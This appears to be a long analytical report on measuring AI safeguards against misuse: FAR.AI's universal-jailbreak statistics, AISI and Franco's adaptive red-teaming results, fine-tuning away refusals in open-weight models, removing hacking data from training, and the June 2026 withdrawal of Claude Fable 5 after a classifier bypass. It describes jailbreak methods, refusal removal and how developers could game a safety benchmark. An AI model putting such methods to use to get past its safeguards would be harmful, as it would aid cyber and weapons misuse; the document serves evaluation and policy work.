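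To get a finite figure, Timm and colleagues ask how common universal jailbreaks could be without the test finding any. If a share p of the candidates works, the chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, or three in 1,000. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. FAR.AI therefore does the calculation as if about three candidates had worked, so an attacker would have to try about 330 on average to find one that works, at a cost of roughly $14,200.

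FAR.AI describes this as 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" that much. But the bound applies to the average cost over many attackers, and some would spend less. If three candidates in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a working one in the first 100 tries, at less than a third of the average cost. The bound is also the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

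### What zero in 1,000 rules out

FAR.AI's chart of the results uses a related calculation, the 95% Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. For an observed rate p in n trials, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down when nothing succeeds. It gives a range from zero to zero, as though 1,000 failures proved that success was impossible. With p = 0, the Wilson interval runs from zero to z²/(n + z²). For 1,000 trials the upper limit is 3.84/1,003.84, or about 0.38%. (The rule of three gives a slightly lower figure because it puts all 5% of the allowed error on one side.)

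The same formula gives a range of 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok 4.5 and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the ranges overlap, so the gap between the models is very unlikely to be due to luck in drawing the 1,000 combinations. The result also makes it unlikely that more than about four in every 1,000 of FAR.AI's possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even so, a 0.38% success rate would mean about 380,000 working jailbreaks among the more than 100 million combinations. The test could easily have missed them, though the interval doesn't show that they exist. The interval also applies only to jailbreaks drawn at random from this set. The expert's 500 failed attempts are further evidence of strength, but one person chose them, so they can't be used to calculate an interval for what another expert might try. A jailbreak that worked on 60% of requests would not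 have counted as universal, but it might be enough for an attacker who needs only one answer.

### Experts who adapt to the model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, instead has its red-teamers adapt their attack to how a model's safeguards respond. AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release and developed a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, the jailbreak drew out forbidden content on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration error prevented AISI from checking whether the final version stopped the attack.

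FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 too, and neither the random nor the expert-guided jailbreaks were universal. OpenAI's repairs may have contributed. Even so, the two findings show that a bound based on random search hardly applies to a skilled person. Six hours of expert work at an assumed $500 an hour would cost $3,000, well under the $14,000 minimum FAR.AI gives for GPT-5.5's successor.

Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a post by a security company, cites OpenAI's system card as reporting that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for that successor in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks supported long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. The system card came out on 9 July, before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, so FAR.AI's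 zero does not show that the earlier jailbreaks were impossible. If AISI succeeded in every round, fixing the attacks it had already reported was evidently not enough to stop it from finding others.

AISI's initial findings on Fable 5 were less severe. They appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Within a few hours, the red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish long ones. AISI called these results interim and was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

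AISI says the hours it spent testing Fable 5 don't measure the model's robustness relative to others, because the testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to longer tasks. It specifically warns against concluding that Fable 5 resisted longer than GPT-5.5. Comparisons of effort can be useful when testers design them for that purpose. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request.

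Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts and says it will update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks at once.

Anthropic got more encouraging results from contests run with the red-teaming company Gray Swan. In a public contest, participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June 2026, they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, though two attempts succeeded on individual tasks. In a private contest on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. However, the contestants had a harder job than many real attackers because they could not automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

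Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind the conversation and break a task into smaller pieces over as many as 400 turns. It completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. Outside specialists at Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an attack to the launch version of the safeguards, then used it to get Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The approach did not produce a universal jailbreak.

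Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single cyber requests, but AISI got such answers within hours. Both results are in the same chapter of the system card and differ much as FAR.AI's and AISI's results do.

### Why both kinds of result can be true

The most important difference is whether an attack can adapt to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out methods that do this through repeated queries, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can work especially well against the strongest models, where static jailbreaks stop making progress. FAR.AI's zeros therefore don't contradict AISI's successes.

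A study of three Anthropic models compares the two approaches more directly. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an automated attacker to work through 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybersecurity to misinformation. Five models from different companies judged the answers, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

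| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that adapts to the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked, even with about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Adaptive search was 50 times as effective against Opus 4.8 and over 100 times as effective against Fable 5. Most of its successes came in the first one or two steps, so an attacker who wants a single answer may not need long to adapt to a model.

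The two tests also measure different things, so their results don't conflict. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single jailbreaks that work on three-quarters of a domain's requests, and found none among its static jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 in any domain. In Franco's study, the attacker could tailor its wording to each request, and the persuasive rewordings and adaptive search together succeeded in 9.2% of cybersecurity attempts on the same model. An attacker with a single goal might therefore succeed against a model even if no universal jailbreak works on it.

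Fable 5's cyber safeguards held up well in both tests. In Franco's study, only 0.28% of cybersecurity attempts against it succeeded, and most of its failures were on other subjects. Misinformation attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time, the highest rate of the three models. FAR.AI did not test misinformation, so its result of zero for Fable 5 does not cover that subject.

Franco argues that much of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came from declining to reply. Fable 5 returned some text in only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded about equally often against the two models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. That comparison helps in understanding the model, but the overall rate seems the better measure of protection against misuse, because an attacker who gets no reply has still been stopped. Declining to reply may also affect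 honest users, whom the study did not include.

The newer Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, especially against persuasive rewordings. Franco used a newer model to attack Fable 5.1 and has not repeated the Fable 5 test with that model, so the change of attacker may explain part of the gap. Franco considers the decline itself better supported than its size. A company can't assume that an old version's test results apply to a new one.

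The percentages depend heavily on the judges. An earlier version of the paper, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges and put the strongest attack's success rate against Opus 4.8 at about 11%, compared with 8.5% in the later version. One of those three judges accepted nearly every apparent success. In the later version, requiring all five judges to agree would cut the combined rate for Opus 4.8 from 5.8% to 1.4%. The ranking is more reliable than the rates, because Fable 5 remains the most robust of the three models under every voting rule.

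### A minimum standard, and how to game it

FAR.AI published its results with a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, developers would use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from FAR.AI's stock can reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering requests and answers separately, and testing jailbreaks in combination. Several developers already use such defences. Anthropic introduced a version of its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July.

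FAR.AI claims that a model that fails the standard is less secure than current methods allow, but that passing doesn't guarantee security. This reasoning is sound. A working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, and the weakness was avoidable if competitors already stop that kind of jailbreak. Passing shows only that the model resisted the attacks that were tried. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed too many times for grading errors to explain.

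How much risk a failure adds is less certain. FAR.AI checked that the answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct, so a confident recipe with a crucial mistake would count as a successful jailbreak. FAR.AI also did not measure uplift.

Passing the test could become less informative if developers train against it. A company could train its classifiers on the 67 building blocks and their combinations until the score reached zero, and still be just as vulnerable to other attacks. Similarly, FAR.AI has seen developers patch the exact wording of popular public jailbreaks, which is why it adapts the underlying ideas instead of copying the prompts. Training against the test is easier because FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication to help them improve their security.

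This kind of training would still do some good, since criminals can find many of the same building blocks online. The danger is that buyers and governments would take a better score as evidence that a model resists attacks in general. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which would give companies a stronger reason to optimise for it. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI kept some attacks back and will revise the standard as methods change. Attacks that developers haven't seen are probably the best protection, because they expose models that have only learned to block the published jailbreaks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero before FAR.AI published the standard, so their scores are less open to this objection than later ones will be.

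Rankings can change quickly. The security company F5 runs a separate leaderboard, and its *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A later ranking, in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 High third and Fable 5.1 seventh. SpaceXAI may have greatly improved its safeguards, or it may have become better at stopping the kinds of attack that leaderboards use. Testers who adapt their attacks to the new Grok model could help show which.

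## Open-weight models and fine-tuning for harm

FAR.AI's jailbreaks had to get past safeguards running on the developers' own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model faces only its trained refusals, and can remove them. So before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as they expected an attacker would, and then measured what it could do.

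### Why refusals count for little

Developers have often judged the safety of an open-weight model by its refusal rate on unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this rate describes only the released model, not a copy that an attacker has retrained. Many attackers don't need to do the training themselves, because other people have posted "uncensored" versions of popular open models.

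One of OpenAI's results shows how misleading a refusal test can be. On a set of open-ended questions about creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above OpenAI's human expert baseline of about 20%. Some of the gain came from new skill, but the released model must already have had some of the ability. When OpenAI retrained the model to remove its refusals, it refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities.

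Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards of hosted models if the developer lets customers train their own versions, but the developer can still inspect and withdraw those versions. A developer that releases weights publicly has to judge the risk beforehand, and should base that judgment on what the model can do without its safeguards.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused. They then trained it further to do as well as possible in biology, with access to web search, and separately in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

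To estimate marginal risk, the researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also included o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, OpenAI's policy defines High as giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a successful jailbreaker could get from it.

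The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, though often by a small margin. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

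In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, used its tools badly and dropped promising approaches too early. Any developer who fixed those faults for ordinary programming would therefore probably make a model better at hacking too.

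Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that was already freely available, but would not substantially advance it. They reported that these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens their conclusion about marginal risk. But they had limited training material and used fairly simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. Performing at o3's level may also have left little room below OpenAI's High threshold in biology, since OpenAI was already treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

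Even with these weaknesses, this test is much better evidence than a refusal rate. OpenAI chose a test that could have produced alarming results, even though it had an interest in a reassuring answer.

### Three methods and the attackers they represent

OpenAI's scores came from automated tests, one of three main ways to evaluate dual-use capability. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that all three involve assumptions about the attacker that developers often don't state.

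In an automated test, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, and software grades the results. Such tests are easy to repeat and good for comparing models. No human helps the model, so they best represent an attacker who hands over the whole job and waits. How well a test represents an attack also depends on the number of attempts it allows. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if it had 367 tries at each. Someone using a private computer to search public source code for flaws could fail that many times without being noticed, but someone attacking a live network would risk detection long before the last try.

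Developers also use automated tests to estimate how much a model would help a human hacker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses short hacking challenges for this purpose and full simulated attacks to measure what a model can do alone. In tests that ended in January 2026, models quickly solved easy and medium challenges but failed those that needed long planning. A short challenge is only indirect evidence of how much a model would help a hacker, because a skilled person might supply the planning that the model lacks.

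In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, steering the model and discarding its bad answers, so the method represents someone who already knows the field. Its results depend heavily on which experts take part and what resources they have. With an open-weight model, the experts can work on a copy that does not refuse requests and spend all their time finding out how much it helps.

Human uplift trials compare a group that attempts a task with the model to a control group that attempts it without. The difference in their performance is the uplift. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. The effect is large and represents beginners well, but the trial did not test whether they could make a weapon.

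The choice of control group matters particularly for open-weight releases. A trial whose control group has only internet search measures what AI adds to the web. To measure what one more open model adds, a developer would need to give the control group the best open model already available to download. A developer could correctly find a fourfold uplift in the first kind of trial and almost none in the second.

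Few developers say precisely which attackers they plan for. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve companies. The startup Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while other companies wrote only of "low-skilled" actors or "terrorists". DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their models' weights, had largely not disclosed what attackers they plan for. They arguably need such a description most, because they cannot correct a wrong assumption about attackers after release.

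### Open models since gpt-oss

The gpt-oss scores are now mostly of historical interest. CAISI, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models on a set of hacking challenges. gpt-oss scored 49.5%, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 each scored 40%, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

By July 2026 the tests had become much harder. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. In one test, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them completed the attack in seven of ten attempts.

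A year earlier, no model in OpenAI's study had completed any of its simulated networks without hints. The networks were different, so this is only a rough measure of progress. The simulated company also had no defenders watching for intruders, and Kimi K3 did much worse at a harder skill, turning a known browser flaw into full control of the target. It failed in all 41 attempts, while the strongest models succeeded in about 20. However, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks it was capable of.

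Open models can also do damage even if they are less capable than the best closed ones. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, the company that had tried to copy hacking skills from Claude. The model turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. An attacker with a modest budget could therefore use an open model to exploit flaws that developers have already fixed.

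### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If developers remove dangerous material from the training data, an attacker who trains away the model's refusals can recover less of it. The attacker then has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous biological material and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. With refusals trained out, the two models did about equally well in biology. This is weak evidence against removal, since a model can probably learn most of a subject from half the data. The researchers suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding biology data back, but they did not test this, and they acknowledge that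 restoring the filtered documents could increase the risk.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested removal more directly in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained fairly small models from scratch on data without material related to biological threats, then tried to teach them the missing subject through fine-tuning. These models resisted the fine-tuning far better than models given protections after their main training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation.

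Hacking ability seems harder to remove from a model than knowledge of dangerous biology. Dangerous biology depends partly on specific facts, which a developer can leave out, whereas hacking draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful. Moonshot found this with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, which is Kimi K3 with much more training on top, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as this training grew, although Moonshot had not set out to train it for hacking. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

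Moonshot then tested the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model had three attempts at each task and had to get its own code running on the target.

| Open-weight model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal (not released) | 90.5% |

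The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the test was Moonshot's own. That matters less when comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro than when comparing them with other companies' models, because Moonshot built both versions and had little reason to make its own remedy look weak.

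Moonshot's scores measure the model as released. An attacker could add security material back through fine-tuning and might recover most of the lost 9.5 points. This would probably be easier than in *Deep Ignorance*, because K3.1 Pro already has the programming skill and whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security. A published fine-tuning test like OpenAI's would help show how much an attacker could recover.

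Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows a limit of OpenAI's method. Wallace and colleagues found that further training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. But Moonshot started from Kimi K3, whose weights anyone could download, and raised its score from 33% to 81% in about three months. Moonshot may have spent far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and it knew its own model well. Even so, a worst-case estimate made at release can become too low when somebody with better methods or more computing power trains the same weights further.

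Removing hacking ability from a model also hinders defenders. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws will probably be somewhat worse at this too. Removal therefore looks more attractive for biological weapons, where few honest users need the missing knowledge, than for cybersecurity.

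### How long a marginal-risk argument lasts

Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It justified releasing K3.1 Pro mainly on the grounds that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. OpenAI had made a similar argument for gpt-oss, but relied more on comparison with other open models.

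Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in July 2026 at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), that estimate rested on 70 tests of narrow skills, and the lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the lag on an index built by the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a newer test on three simulated networks with stronger defences. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the lag in general ability by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the same score.

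| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The five months run from the launch of Mythos 5 in June to the release of Kimi's weights in November. The result roughly supports Moonshot's claim to be at least three months behind. The lag also grows each day until a better open model appears. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

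Moonshot's argument can be true of every release and still set no limit on the danger. A rule that open models must stay three months behind permits open weights as capable at hacking as the best closed model was three months earlier. As closed models improve, the rule allows more danger, so the argument gives a little less reassurance with each release. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of small steps could bring open models to a high level of risk without any one release standing out. They recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well.

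An open model can be months behind the best closed model and still be the most capable one that a particular criminal can use. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public can't do that, so full ability is the wrong baseline for many attackers. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks, and anyone able to run it can now get that performance without having to defeat Anthropic's safeguards.

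The better baseline is the strongest open model already available, and Moonshot has a reasonable case by that standard. According to its own figures, the released K3.1 Pro is slightly worse than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash at exploiting flaws, but would have been better without the data removal. The removal was small, but it may have kept Moonshot from publishing the strongest open model for this kind of attack. Running a model with nearly three trillion parameters also takes expensive hardware, so many petty criminals would have to rent it or use a smaller model.

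The argument is much weaker for open developers as a group, since each release makes the next one look harmless. An absolute ceiling, above which a developer would not publish weights whatever its rivals had done, would prevent this. However, a company that adopted one alone would lose users while similar models' weights stayed available elsewhere. Governments have recognised that restricting open-weight releases is one of the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang finds that they have no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

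For now, the lag between closed and open models is mainly useful as a warning. When a closed model shows a new ability to attack networks, defenders can expect an open model to match it within about half a year, and perhaps sooner. That is enough time to fix many of the flaws the closed model can find, if the people responsible for the software have access to the model or its findings. It is probably too little time for hospitals, utilities and other organisations that take years to replace old systems.

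## Claude Fable 5, withdrawn and restored in June 2026

A company that hosts its own model can switch it off within hours, which is impossible with an open model once its weights are released. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the US government had responded with export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The two sides disagreed about how much the bypass would have helped an attacker, and some of the evidence needed to settle the question is still not public.

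### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to members of Project Glasswing, the closed network of partners that had been using Mythos Preview since April to find and repair flaws in important software. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

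Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of them passes a request to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's own apps notify the user. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began storing all traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests.

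### How Fable 5 sorts cyber requests

Defenders need much of the same help as attackers, so Fable 5 is not supposed to refuse every request related to hacking. In July Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
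| High-risk dual use | Testing an organisation's defences by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, installing security updates, training staff | Allow |

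The categories reflect how much attackers gain from a task compared with defenders. Security teams regularly do some tasks on the prohibited list, such as testing whether a program can evade detection, but Anthropic judges that attackers would gain far more from Fable's help. In the high-risk category, the same work can be criminal or legitimate, depending on who does it and whether the system's owner has agreed. A classifier can't determine either from the text of a request, so Fable blocks these requests from everyone, including legitimate professionals.

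Requests to find vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder into a program, are especially hard to classify. Anthropic wants Fable to help find flaws that many other models could find, since defenders benefit from knowing what to repair and attackers have other ways to learn about those flaws. It wants to block "high-uplift" finding, the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. This policy is sensible but hard to apply. Someone who submits a program for checking usually doesn't know what flaws it contains, so the request doesn't identify them for the classifier. A classifier that reads the answer has more information, but it would still have to determine whether a rival company's model could have found the same flaw.

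The correct risk category for a request also changes over time. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in about six months, so by December an open-weight model might be able to find a flaw that only Mythos 5 could find in June. Anthropic would then have to move the request from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, even though Fable had not changed.

### The safety margin and what it costs

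Anthropic handles this uncertainty with a safety margin, meaning that its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. The margin includes much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

A wide margin catches more of the dangerous requests and makes some jailbreaks less useful. A prompt that shifts the classifier's judgement only slightly unlocks requests inside the margin, which were unlikely to do harm. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It considers a jailbreak more serious if it unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and most serious if it is universal.

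A wider margin makes the classifier block more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security workers send a million harmless requests and attackers send 1,000 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 20,000 harmless requests (2%) and misses ten harmful ones (1%). With a wider margin, it blocks 100,000 harmless requests (10%) and misses one harmful one (0.1%). The wider margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 80,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if each of the nine could have shut down a hospital, but it isn't if the attackers could have got the same answers from another model.

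Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions probably understates the burden on security workers, because it averages in people who only want help with an essay or a spreadsheet. The switch to Opus 4.8 softens the effect but does not always happen. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, a flagged API request got an outright refusal unless the customer had set up a fallback. Independent evaluators had to choose between scoring these refusals as failures and letting Opus answer some of the questions in a test of Fable.

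### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and was among the first members of Glasswing. In launch week, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

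At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and a source close to the company said that officials had not objected.

Accounts of 12 June differ on how much warning and explanation Anthropic received, but in all of them the company kept Fable online until the government forced it to act. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026),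 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

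US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as millions of possible customers. It did not formally ban the models for Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

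### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, so Amazon's method gave attackers nothing new. This argument about marginal risk depends on whether the comparison with other models was fair and whether Amazon's results showed everything the bypass could do.

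In its post of 30 June, Anthropic reported that in its own tests Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models. But the company did not publish how many attempts each model had, how many false alarms it raised or how much of the surrounding code it was given. These details matter because a tester who already knows where a flaw is can make a weak model look much better by giving it only the few relevant lines.

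Outside support for the comparison is limited. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, who has long experience of how companies handle reported flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the report described ordinary defensive work and should never have led to export controls. She seems to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Anthropic chose her, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also assessed Amazon's results rather than reporting a test of her own.

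Even so, this part of Anthropic's argument is probably true. Amazon and the government both had the report and could have repeated the comparison in an afternoon, so Anthropic would have taken a large risk by making it up.

The larger weakness is that one report of a bypass doesn't show the most it could do. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. This is a reasonable way to test safeguards, because the testers know what the model should find, but it can't show whether the same bypass would have let Fable find the difficult flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If weaker models can also find the easy flaws, Amazon's results were unremarkable, but someone else might have used the bypass to look for harder ones.

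Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which may be accurate about Amazon's results. To support the broader claim that the bypass was harmless, Anthropic would have needed to try the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, then publish how many Fable found. It reported no such test in its posts about the case. A difficult flaw might have set off a different classifier, or monitoring might have caught an attacker who kept looking for one. Both are plausible, but the fact that Haiku could do what Fable did doesn't establish either.

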